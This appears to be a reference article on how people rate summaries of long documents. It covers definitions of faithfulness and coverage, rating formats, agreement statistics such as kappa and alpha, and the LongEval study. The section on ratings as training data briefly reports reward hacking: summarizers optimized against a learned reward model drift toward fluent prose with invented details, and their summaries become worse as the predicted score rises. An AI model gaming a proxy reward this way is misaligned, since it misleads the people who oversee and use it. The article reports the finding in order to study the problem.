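# Reliability and cost of human evaluation for summaries of long documents

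## What raters of long-document summaries are asked to do

In human evaluation, people read summaries, usually machine-written ones, and judge how good they are. Researchers generally treat these judgments as the gold standard and check cheaper automatic methods against them. Rating a summary of a news article is light work, because the article is only a few hundred words long and the rater can keep all of it in mind. A rater of long-document summaries has to read a longer source, such as a short story, a scientific article, a government report or a novel, before judging a few paragraphs about it. Much of the difficulty comes from the source's length.

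Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) gave raters a typical task in *SQuALITY*. They hired writers to summarize science fiction stories by answering questions about them, and had people rate these summaries alongside machine-written ones. The stories average about 5,200 words and the summaries about 227. Raters get both and have to judge whether the summary is right. Just reading the story takes 20 to 40 minutes.

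One of the stories is Laumer's *Retief of the Red-Tape Mountain* (1962), in which the diplomat Retief travels to the planet Adobe to stop a war between human settlers and the native Jaq. According to one human-written summary, the war began when a settler shot a Jaq, and the Jaqs concluded that humans were sportsmen like themselves and responded by killing two cows. To confirm this, a rater has to combine information from two scenes. In the first, settlers around a campfire tell Retief about the shooting and the cattle, and one of them says the raid was revenge. In the second, a Jaq leader explains over dinner in the desert that his people took the humans for fellow sportsmen and wanted to offer them some activity. A rater who remembered only the campfire scene would mark the summary's sentence as incorrect, even though it is accurate.

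Machine-written summaries can contain cruder errors. One model that Wang and colleagues tested wrote that a large Flap-jack with lobster-like talons greets Retief on arrival. In the story, Flap-jacks look like old blankets, and Retief is met first by a missile and then by a bullet from a settler named Potter.

### Faithfulness, coverage and coherence

A summary is faithful if everything in it is stated in the source or follows from it. Wang and colleagues count a statement as a factual error if it contradicts the story, or if the story does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail it. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) used this definition in *LONGEVAL* for an experiment on rating methods. Under it, even a true statement is an error if the source does not support it. Their instructions give the example of a source about vitamin C that lists several fruits but not apples.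 If a summary says that apples contain vitamin C, raters must mark the statement as an error.

Accepting only the source as evidence can change which summaries score higher. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five language models and checked their claims against outside knowledge. On a set of science news, where writers often add an explanation for lay readers, the human summaries scored below the average of the models when only the source counted as evidence. Their scores recovered when outside knowledge also counted.

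"Heavily imply" leaves room for judgment, and even the answer to a worked example can be disputed. Krishna and colleagues showed their raters the claim that Potter and his team do not trust the Embassy, next to a passage in which Potter apologizes for shooting at Retief. The answer they supplied is no, because the passage has no bearing on the claim. But elsewhere in the story, Potter complains that the settlers have been calling for help and adds, "you know these Embassy stooges." Another settler expects a bureaucrat who will order them off their farms. Someone who had read the whole story could fairly answer yes.

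Coverage is whether the summary includes what matters in the source. For Wang and colleagues, that means every detail of the story that is relevant to the question. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which used short Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) told raters to consider what someone who read only the summary would miss. Raters need the source to judge coverage, because the summary alone doesn't show what was left out.

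A summary can be faithful and still cover very little. In one of the posts, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary mentioned both worries but wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other said only that she expected to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four raters preferred the inaccurate summary and three preferred the accurate one.

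Coherence is how clear and logically connected a summary is, and a rater can judge it from the summary alone. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had raters judge the coherence of summaries of 100 recently published books without seeing the books. The raters marked confusing passages and wrote down the question each one raised, which took about half an hour per summary. In one summary, a character married his brother to a woman the rater took to be their mother, and the rater asked how a mother and son could marry. The question shows that the passage can confuse a reader, but only someone with the book could tell whether the summarizer made a mistake or the novelist wrote something strange. By contrast, the sentence about the lobster-like Flap-jack reads smoothly but is false.

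### Rating formats

Raters give their judgments in one of four main formats. The answers below are invented, for an imaginary summary of the Retief story.

| Format | What a rater's answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Points scale | Faithfulness: 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| Score from 1 to 100 | Faithfulness: 38 |
| Choice between two summaries | Summary B is better than Summary A |
| Verdict on each unit | "Retief is not Lemuel's cousin": yes. "Lemuel knocks down Retief": no |

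The meaning of a score depends on the instructions given to raters. Krishna and colleagues reserved 5 out of 5 for summaries that are mostly or entirely correct, so a long summary with one false sentence could earn full marks. Stiennon and colleagues used a seven-point accuracy scale and allowed at most 5 if the summary contained anything that was not in the post, so the same error would lower the highest possible score by two points.

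The 1 to 100 score works the same way on a finer scale. In *SQuALITY*, each rater saw two machine-written summaries and one human-written summary side by side, so the scores also ranked the three. The human summaries averaged 94.1 for correctness (another name for faithfulness) and 88.8 for coverage, while the better of the two models averaged 45.4 and 24.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's relatively high correctness partly to vagueness. Because a generic summary contains few details, little in it can be wrong, but it also leaves out most of the story.

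Raters may be asked to choose the better of two summaries, which spares them from having to settle on a score. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), raters received 90 documents, each with two anonymous summaries in random order. Some researchers also record how sure the rater is, as Stiennon and colleagues did on a nine-point scale. A choice doesn't show how good either summary is, and the better one may still be full of errors.

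A points scale and a 1 to 100 score are both whole-summary ratings: the rater gives one number for the entire text. In unit-level judgment the rater works through the summary piece by piece, and the researcher averages the verdicts. If a summary has *n* units, and *v* is 1 for a unit that the source supports and 0 for one that it does not, the faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

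A summary with 17 of its 20 units supported scores 0.85. Every unit has the same weight, so a wrong name for a minor character lowers the score as much as a wrong ending. Some units don't fit a yes or no answer, so in *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) also let raters of book summaries answer "partial support" or "can't verify".

A stricter way to combine the verdicts is to call a summary faithful only if every unit is. Under that rule, a summary with 19 supported units and one unsupported one scores 0 instead of 0.95. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) point out in *Averaging Bias* that researchers usually assume the strict rule when they collect a single label, faithful or unfaithful, for a whole summary. Raters may not follow that rule when they choose the label.

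Raters have usually judged the summary as a whole. Among 44 papers from 2018 to 2022 in which people rated long summaries, Krishna and colleagues counted 24 that used a points scale, 13 that asked raters to choose between two summaries, and 4 that asked for a yes or no on each sentence.

### Typical lengths

Krishna and colleagues also tabulated average lengths in the most used datasets. The figures for whole books come from Kim and colleagues, who counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

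| Dataset | Source | Summary | Source length ÷ summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical articles) | 3,092 words | 205 words | 15 |
| SQuALITY (short stories) | 5,194 words | 227 words | 23 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 5,906 words | 163 words | 36 |
| GovReport (government reports) | 7,551 words | 547 words | 14 |
| FABLES (novels) | 121,467 tokens | 594 tokens | 204 |

Krishna and colleagues swap the source lengths of PubMed and SQuALITY at one point in their text. Their table lists the lengths correctly, and its SQuALITY figure matches Wang and colleagues' own count of the length of their stories.

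Comparing the novels with the other documents requires converting tokens to words. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) reports an average of 7,648 tokens per SQuALITY story, or nearly one and a half tokens per word. At that ratio, the average novel in FABLES has roughly 80,000 words or a little more, though the ratio varies because different models split words differently. A rater who read a novel at the same pace as the SQuALITY stories would need about five to eleven hours, and would then judge a summary of about 400 words.

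### What the ratings are for

Researchers use human ratings to rank summarization systems. Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (similar to coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Some summaries were written by people and others by models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence.

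If raters scored fluent summaries a fifth of a point too high for faithfulness, the narrowest of these leads would disappear. Rating more summaries would not restore it, because averaging cancels random errors but not a bias that all the raters share. Liu and colleagues suspect that a similar bias affected earlier studies, where people gave only an overall preference and may have judged fluency instead of content. But an overall judgment need not favor the fluent text, since their own raters also ranked the summaries overall and still put the human one ahead in 66 to 90 percent of pairings, depending on the model.

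Ratings also serve as training data. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 choices between summaries and used them to train a reward model, which predicts which of two summaries a person would prefer. They then trained a summarizer to produce text that the reward model scores highly. For each pair, training the reward model means minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

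where *r* is the reward model's score for a summary and σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score pulls ahead, whatever the rater's reason for preferring it. If raters pass over invented details because the prose is good, training raises the score of good prose with invented details, and the summarizer drifts toward producing it.

In an earlier project with a similar method, the hired raters liked the trained model's summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training and supervising their raters more closely. Even so, their reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, human raters preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 63 percent of the time. Optimizing hard against an earlier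 reward model eventually produced summaries that people liked less as the predicted score rose.

Researchers also use human ratings to test automatic metrics and model raters. The usual test is correlation, or how closely the scores rise and fall with those of human raters. ROUGE, a long-standing metric, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between one version of ROUGE and human ratings of overall quality across all their summaries, but −0.07 among the machine-written summaries alone. Scores from that version were useful for distinguishing human-written summaries from machine-written ones, but not for comparing the quality of machine-written summaries.

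If a human rater overlooks a false sentence and a model rater catches it, a test that treats the human label as correct marks the model wrong. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in four benchmarks, made up mostly of short news summaries. They had five language models judge each sentence and compared the results with the single label that human raters had given the whole summary. On two benchmarks, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they matched the strict rule, under which one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. A person then checked a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that human raters had passed, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A metric that tolerates one bad sentence in a good summary can therefore score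 higher against such labels than a metric that applies the strict rule.

### Reliability and cost

Anyone who relies on human ratings needs to know how reliable they are and what they cost. For ratings to be reliable, different raters have to reach the same verdict on the same summary, and that verdict has to be right. Raters can agree on a wrong verdict if, for example, they both remember only the campfire scene and so mark the sentence about sportsmen as an error.

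Most of the cost is for raters' time, which they spend reading the source and then judging each summary of it. Wang and colleagues paid raters $8 to rate 15 summaries of a story, and another $8 if they had not read the story before. Reading takes up a far larger share of the total for a novel, and this affects what researchers choose to measure. Chang and colleagues did not measure faithfulness because the books were too long to check the summaries against. Kim and colleagues measured it by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure.

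## How agreement between raters is measured

Researchers measure agreement by having two or more people rate the same summaries and then comparing their answers. Scores and yes-or-no verdicts need different measures, and the same ratings can look reliable by one measure and unreliable by another.

| Measure | Suits | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Scores for whole summaries | Ignored |
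| Percent agreement | Yes-or-no units | Ignored |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes-or-no units, two raters | From how often each rater gives each answer |
| Fleiss' kappa | Yes-or-no units, several raters | From how often the raters together give each answer |
| Randolph's kappa | Yes-or-no units, several raters | Every answer equally likely |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Units or scales, any number of raters | From all the ratings pooled |
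| Intraclass correlation | Scores on a scale | Ignored; compares raters' differences with differences between summaries |

### Spread and percent agreement

The standard deviation is the typical distance of the raters' scores from their mean. If *m* raters give one summary the scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ with mean $\bar{s}$, it is

$$SD = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(s_j-\bar{s})^2}$$

If raters give a summary scores of 70, 80 and 90, the standard deviation is about 8. Krishna and colleagues averaged this standard deviation over their summaries. For the SQuALITY stories, the average was 18.5 points for whole-summary ratings and 6.8 for unit-level scores.

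A small standard deviation in scores doesn't mean that raters agreed about the text. If two raters each reject 3 of a summary's 20 units, both score it 0.85 and the standard deviation is zero. But if they rejected no units in common, they disagree on 6 of the 20.

Percent agreement, the share of units on which raters gave the same verdict, reveals the problem: it is 70 percent here. With three raters, researchers can count the units on which all three match or the pairs of raters who match. When three people answer yes or no, they are either unanimous or split two to one, and in a split one pair out of three matches. If a share *A* of the units is unanimous, the pairwise agreement is therefore

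$$P = A + \frac{1-A}{3}$$

In the study by Krishna and colleagues, all raters agreed on 82 percent of SQuALITY units and 74 percent of PubMed units. Pairs of raters therefore agreed on about 88 percent of units for SQuALITY and 83 percent for PubMed.

### Kappa and a worked example

Percent agreement is flattering when most units deserve the same verdict. Two raters who never opened the source and rejected one unit in 20 at random would still match on 90.5 percent of units, nearly always because both said yes. Kappa subtracts the matches that such guessing would produce. In Cohen's version, for two raters,

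$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{c} p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of units to which the first and second rater gave answer *c*. The two guessers get a kappa of 0. The raters who each rejected three different units get −0.18, because they matched less often than guessers with the same habits would.

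The FABLES study of book summaries has a high percent agreement and a much lower kappa. For two of the books, Kim and colleagues hired an additional rater who had also read them, which gave them 115 claims with two verdicts each. The raters matched on 105 claims, or 91.3 percent, and kappa was 0.621. Solving the formula for chance agreement gives

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.913 - 0.621}{1 - 0.621} \approx 0.77$$

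If the raters had guessed, they would have agreed on about 89 of the 115 claims. They agreed on 16 more than that, out of a possible 26, which is a ratio of about 0.62.

Chance agreement was so high because most of the claims were faithful. Two people who each answer "faithful" 87 percent of the time would agree on about 77 percent of claims by chance, without knowing the book. If both raters accepted claims at roughly that rate, each rejected about 15 of the 115. Since they disagreed on 10 claims, they would have both rejected only about 10. When one rater rejected a claim, the other would then have rejected it about two times in three, well below their overall agreement of 91.3 percent.

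The kappa is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.85 by the usual large-sample approximation. In another field, *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) reports an interval of 0.60 to 0.85 around a kappa of 0.74 for 120 newspaper articles. The 115 claims in FABLES also come from only two books and make up less than 4 percent of the dataset, so they are weak evidence about the other 24 books.

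### Why kappa falls as summarizers improve

As summaries get more accurate, raters say yes more often, so chance agreement rises and leaves less room for agreement beyond chance. If two raters each give the wrong verdict on 5 percent of units, independently of one another, their percent agreement stays the same however accurate the summaries are.

| Units that are faithful | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Rejections that are mistaken |
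|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.81 | 5% |
| 70% | 90.5% | 56% | 0.78 | 11% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 76% | 0.61 | 32% |
| 98% | 90.5% | 87% | 0.25 | 72% |

The middle rows are realistic. Kim and colleagues' raters accepted 69 percent of the claims in Mixtral's summaries and 91 percent of those in Claude 3 Opus's, so equally good raters would have a lower kappa on Claude's summaries.

This makes fixed cut-offs hard to defend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. Under this rule, the imaginary raters' agreement would go from strong to unacceptable even though their error rate had not risen. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted.

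Kappa falls partly because of its formula, but also because rejections become less reliable. When almost everything is faithful, even a careful rater's few mistakes outnumber the real errors, so most rejections are false alarms, as the last column shows. Anyone estimating how many errors a very good summarizer makes has to rely on those rejections.

### Fleiss' and Randolph's kappa

Krishna and colleagues had three raters per unit, so they used two versions of kappa that allow for more than two. Both start from the share of matching pairs. If *n* raters judge unit *i* and $n_{ic}$ of them give answer *c*, the agreement on that unit is

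$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c} n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

Two yeses and a no give 1/3, as before. The average of $P_i$ over all units takes the place of $p_o$ in the kappa formula. The versions differ only in what they count as chance:

$$p_e^{\text{Fleiss}} = \sum_c p_c^2, \qquad p_e^{\text{Randolph}} = \frac{1}{k}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of all verdicts that went to answer *c*, and *k* is the number of possible answers. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement by assuming that random guesses would follow the raters' overall shares of each answer, while Randolph's assumes that every answer is equally likely. Krishna and colleagues published the unanimous shares and kappas below, and the other rows are calculated from them.

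| | SQuALITY | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters match | 82% | 74% |
| Pairs of raters match | 88% | 83% |
| Chance agreement, Randolph | 50% | 50% |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Chance agreement, Fleiss | 54% | 63% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The two kappas are nearly equal on SQuALITY because the verdicts were fairly balanced. Fleiss' kappa puts chance agreement there at 54 percent, which means that one answer made up about 64 percent of the verdicts. On PubMed one answer made up about 76 percent, presumably "yes", since many of those summaries copy heavily from the source. This imbalance raises chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa, while the other kappa keeps it at 50 percent, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.53 and the other is 0.65.

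Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 on SQuALITY but 0.53 on PubMed. Only about half of that difference is because raters matched less often on PubMed. With SQuALITY's chance level, the PubMed raters would have scored about 0.63. The rest is because the PubMed verdicts were more lopsided, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

Some researchers prefer a measure such as Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when raters give one answer much more often than the others. For yes-or-no questions, it sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where *q* is the share of yes answers, so the correction shrinks as the answers become more one-sided. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered yes to one question in only 11.8 percent of cases, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.411 but an AC1 of 0.846.

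The higher figure is not necessarily fairer, because the two guessers who never opened the source would get an AC1 of about 0.90 and a Randolph's kappa of 0.81. A reader could not use either measure to tell them from people who checked each unit of a very accurate summary. Percent agreement, the share of yes answers and an ordinary kappa together give the reader a better basis for judging the ratings than any one of them alone.

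### Measures for scales

On a points scale, a 4 and a 5 are a near miss and a 1 and a 5 are a clash, but the kappas above count both simply as disagreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha does so too, and it also works when some raters skipped some summaries, which is useful when few people have read the same book. It compares two amounts of disagreement:

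$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores, $D_o$ can be the average squared difference between two ratings of the same summary, and $D_e$ the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole set. Alpha also works for units judged yes or no, with the squared difference replaced by a distance of 0 when two ratings match and 1 when they differ.

Suppose two raters score three summaries (5, 4), (4, 4) and (2, 1). Then $D_o$ is 0.67, $D_e$ is 4.53, and alpha is 0.85. If the poor third summary is replaced by a good one that gets (5, 4), $D_o$ stays the same because the raters' scores differ by as much as before. But all the scores are now 4 or 5, so $D_e$ drops to 0.53 and alpha to −0.25. Uniformly good summaries therefore lower alpha, as they do kappa.

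The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between summaries and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between raters' scores for the same summary, then for a single rating and for the mean of *k* ratings it is

$$ICC(1,1) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2}, \qquad ICC(1,k) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2/k}$$

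If true differences between summaries and rater error contribute equal variance to the ratings, one rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the mean of three has 0.75. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single rater's grade was 0.571, while the intraclass correlation for the panel's mean was 0.802. A study that reports only the reliability of the mean can make its individual raters seem more reliable than they are.

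James lists other versions of the intraclass correlation, which differ in how they treat a consistently strict rater. If one rater gives every summary 10 points less than a colleague does, a version that measures absolute agreement will be lower, but one that measures only consistency won't. Consistency is enough for ranking systems if every rater scores every system, but a claim that a system is 85 percent faithful requires absolute agreement.

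*LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) reports several measures of agreement for the same ratings. Three people rated claims from summaries of long financial reports on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged whether the numbers were right, whether the source supported the analysis, and whether the summary tied each number to the right explanation.

| Property | Claims | All three identical | All within one point | Alpha |
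|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 167 | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
| Analysis | 171 | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| Link between them | 139 | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

Alpha is highest for the numbers, even though raters gave identical scores least often there and most often for the link. Allowing a one-point difference also raises agreement surprisingly little, so raters were not mostly hesitating between neighboring points. For analysis it adds only 3.5 percentage points, and on about a quarter of the claims two raters were at least two points apart. These raters disagreed about whether the claim was supported at all, even though they were given the relevant passages and did not have to search the report.

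### From single summaries to a system's score

Systems can sometimes be compared reliably even when raters agree poorly on single summaries, because averaging removes much of the noise. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 crowd workers rate the coherence of news summaries on a seven-point scale, with three workers per summary. Alpha was only 0.22, but when Steen and Markert split the ratings into halves that shared neither raters nor documents, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. The study compared only five sets of summaries, one of them human-written, and their averages ranged from 3.5 to 5.3, so they were fairly easy to tell apart.

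To show how far a system's average depends on its raters, Krishna and colleagues used the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating a study by drawing again and again from the data it already has. With three raters per summary, it works like this:

1. Take the three scores for the system's first summary. Draw three times from them at random, putting each score back after drawing it, so that the same rater may come up twice or even three times.
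2. Make a fresh draw in the same way for each of the system's other summaries.
3. Average all the drawn scores to get one possible score for the system.
4. Repeat the whole procedure many times, say 1,000.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The remaining range is the 95 percent confidence interval.

Suppose a system has two summaries, one rated 60, 70 and 80 and the other 40, 40 and 70. Its average score is 60. One round might draw 70, 70 and 80 for the first summary and 40, 70 and 70 for the second, which average 66.7. When raters disagree more, the scores vary more between rounds and the interval is wider. If all three raters gave a summary the same score, every draw for that summary is identical, even if they all missed the same error.

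Every round uses the same documents, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of documents. Krishna and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of the raters. But a system that did well on these stories might do worse on others. If its scores vary from story to story with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over 20 stories has a margin of error of about ±6.6 points, even with perfect raters. A bootstrap that draws the documents first and then the raters within each summary would include both sources of uncertainty.

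Drawing raters afresh for each summary makes the interval too narrow when raters have consistent habits. If one rater is always harsh, the draws will include that rater too often for some summaries and too rarely for others, so the effect largely cancels out in the average. But in a real repetition of the study, a harsh rater would lower the scores of every summary he or she rated.

Raters can favor particular systems, which can change how the systems rank, whereas being equally harsh on all of them does not change the ranking. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which raters with such preferences judged equally good systems. When the same three people rated every summary, standard significance tests, which ignore who gave which rating, found a difference in about 40 percent of the trials instead of the intended 5 percent.

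### Why raters disagree

None of these measures shows why raters disagree. A rater may have been careless, the instructions may have been unclear, or the text may allow two readings. The remedy is to replace the rater in the first case, rewrite the instructions in the second, and accept the disagreement as a fact about the summary in the third.

Carelessness is easiest to detect with planted errors, because the right answer is known. On a screening test with altered clauses, Krishna and colleagues' crowd workers had a kappa of 0.15, while their freelancers had a kappa of 0.71. Both groups saw the same clauses and answered the same question, so ambiguity can't explain the gap, but either carelessness or lack of skill could.

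Unclear instructions tend to produce consistent differences between raters, even when they all make an effort. Krishna and colleagues described only the two ends of their 0 to 5 scale, so each rater had to decide what a 2 or a 3 meant. Liu and colleagues also described the middle, where a 3 for faithfulness means that one or two statements are imprecise or weakly supported. Two raters who notice the same two flaws are more likely to give the same score under Liu and colleagues' instructions.

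Raters can differ consistently even when the labels have definitions. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to judging faithfulness. Pairwise kappa ranged from 0.31 to 0.41. One person chose "neither" most often and another "contradicts". With long sources, raters could differ in a similar way, with one rejecting whatever the source doesn't state outright and another accepting what it strongly suggests.

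Some claims are ambiguous enough that careful raters can defend opposite verdicts. One summary in FABLES described a character named Forest as torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past actions. A rater rejected the claim, writing that Forest makes no real effort to confront them, but another reader of the novel might see that effort. Kim and colleagues classed 7.2 percent of the rejections they analyzed as subjective.

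Ambiguity also explains why agreement can vary within one task. In *MAPLE*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had the same two people mark which sentences of medical abstracts dealt with each of 16 topics. Kappa was at least 0.93 for plain facts such as funding, but 0.44 for the comparison treatment. Chu and colleagues attribute the low figure to trials of combined drugs, where it isn't always clear which treatment is being tested and which is the comparison.

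Raters who disagree about an ambiguous case don't necessarily feel unsure. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels for a pair of sentences but chose just one in 83 percent of their responses. Much of the variation in labels came from differences between people. Asking raters how confident they are will therefore miss many ambiguous units, and asking for their reasons works better. Their reasons can also reveal disagreement behind matching labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that people understood the text differently while giving the same label in about 13 percent of cases.

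### Whether a rater agrees with himself or herself

A rater who gives different verdicts on the same claim on different days can't agree reliably with anyone else. Kim and colleagues checked for this without asking raters to repeat work. Each rater judged five summaries of the same book, written by different models, and these summaries often made the same claim in different words. For example, two summaries of the novel *Wildfire* said that Aurora suffers from her father's lack of interest in her.

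A check on five randomly chosen books compared the first summary a rater judged with the last. Of the 127 claims in the first summaries, 46 matched the meaning of a claim in the last. The rater gave both claims in each of these 46 pairs the same label, having judged three other summaries in between.

Raters were consistent in all 46 pairs, but the true rate of inconsistency could still be as high as about 6 percent. The claims were probably easy to judge, since a point that two models both include is likely to be a prominent part of the plot, and some raters may have remembered their earlier answer. Even so, the result makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the 10 disagreements among the 115 claims that two people rated. Lasting differences in how the two raters had read or remembered the book are a more likely explanation. Such differences wouldn't make a rater inconsistent, because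 someone who misremembers a scene will misjudge every claim about it in the same way.

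## Whole-summary ratings compared with clause-by-clause judgments

Clause-by-clause judgments show where two raters disagree about a summary, while overall scores of 60 and 80 out of 100 show only that they disagree. To test whether judging each clause also leads to more consistent scores, Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment on the same 120 summaries of SQuALITY stories and PubMed articles.

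### The LongEval experiment

Three people rated each summary as a whole, and three people judged each of its units. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused the 1 to 100 correctness scores from Wang and colleagues. For the articles, they hired three freelancers to score each summary from 0 to 5.

Krishna and colleagues split sentences into units, often clauses, at conjunctions and punctuation marks because whole sentences in both datasets contained too much information. They estimate that a 24-word summary has two or three units, which implies about 24 units in a 227-word SQuALITY summary. Raters saw the summary with one unit highlighted and answered yes if the source supported everything in that unit. A summary's score from one rater is the share of units the rater accepted, and a system's score is the average over its summaries.

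Humans wrote some of the summaries, and models from 2020 to 2022 generated the rest. The PubMed models copied heavily from the source. In LongT5's summaries, 87 percent of two-word sequences also occurred in the source, compared with 54 percent in the human-written ones. For half of the PubMed models' summaries, Krishna and colleagues therefore prevented the model from copying six words in a row, which reduced the overlap to the human level.

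The table gives the average standard deviation between the three raters' scores for a summary, on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Averaged unit verdicts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 | 63% |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 | 38% |
| PubMed, limited copying | 11.7 | 9.3 | 21% |

Krishna and colleagues also measured how precisely an automatic metric could be tested against each set of ratings, using the bootstrap to put a confidence interval around each metric's correlation with the human scores. On PubMed, the intervals were 0.35 wide on average with whole-summary ratings and 0.15 wide with unit verdicts. For a metric with a measured correlation of 0.40, the interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.58 with whole-summary ratings and from about 0.32 to 0.48 with unit verdicts.

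Whole-summary ratings and clause-by-clause judgments ranked the systems in the same order. On SQuALITY, the human summaries ranked first, followed by those of BART-DPR, which retrieves relevant passages before writing, and plain BART. On PubMed with limited copying, the order was human, LongT5, and BigBird. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the two methods agree on average and that researchers should prefer clause-by-clause judgments for long summaries.

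The fact that both methods rank the summaries in the same order is weak evidence that they measure the same thing. The human summaries of the stories were far better than the models', so almost any method would put them first. That leaves one pair of models to order in each dataset, and two unrelated methods would agree on both pairs by chance one time in four.

### Why averaging narrows the spread

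Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them. If a rater's slips on different units are independent, and *s* is the standard deviation of a single verdict, then the standard deviation of the average over *n* units is

$$SD = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose each rater gets one verdict in ten wrong at random. The resulting standard deviation is $100\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 30$ points for a single unit, which scores either 0 or 100, but only $30/\sqrt{24}$, or about 6 points, for a summary with 24 units. A few wrong rejections and a few wrong acceptances mostly cancel out.

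Averaging over units also lowers the standard deviation for raters who pay no attention. Raters who tossed a coin for every unit would have a standard deviation of 50 points on one unit and about 10 on the average of 24. That is lower than for any of the whole-summary ratings in the table, which came from people who had read the source. So a small standard deviation doesn't show that raters judged well. In this experiment, raters agreed on individual units far more often than chance would predict, which rules out coin-tossing.

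Averaging also shrinks the differences between summaries. A summary's units include both true and false statements, and as more of them are averaged, most summaries' scores move toward the same middle value. If the differences between summaries shrink as fast as the disagreement between raters, the summaries are no easier to tell apart.

Averaging judgments of individual facts seems to have barely improved agreement between raters in a large study of news summaries. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers check whether a summary contained each fact on a list, with about 11 facts per article in the largest test set. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.753 for single facts and 0.757 for the averaged scores, although averaging 11 independent verdicts should cut the spread between raters by a factor of more than three.

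### Leniency does not average out

The square-root rule requires independent errors, but raters tend to be consistently lenient or strict. Suppose a summary has 24 units, 5 of which the source suggests without stating. A lenient rater accepts all five and gives the summary 100, while a strict rater rejects them and gives it 79. If the summary were twice as long, with 10 doubtful units out of 48, the gap would still be 21 points.

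If any two of a rater's deviations within a summary have a correlation of *ρ*, the formula becomes

$$SD = s\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Krishna and colleagues' published figures allow a rough check. On SQuALITY, pairs of raters gave different verdicts on about 12 percent of units. The variance of a single verdict is half of that, 0.06, so *s* is about 24.5 points. If each rater's slips were independent across 24 units, the standard deviation between raters' scores should be 5 points or less. It was actually 6.8, which is consistent with a correlation of about 0.04 between a rater's slips.

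Even such a small correlation limits how much more units can reduce the standard deviation. With 100 units instead of 24, it would fall to 2.5 points if slips were independent, but only to about 5.3 with this correlation. The estimated correlation depends on the number of units per summary, which Krishna and colleagues give only approximately. If the summaries had 13 units on average, independent slips alone would explain the standard deviation of 6.8 points.

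### What else differed between the two methods

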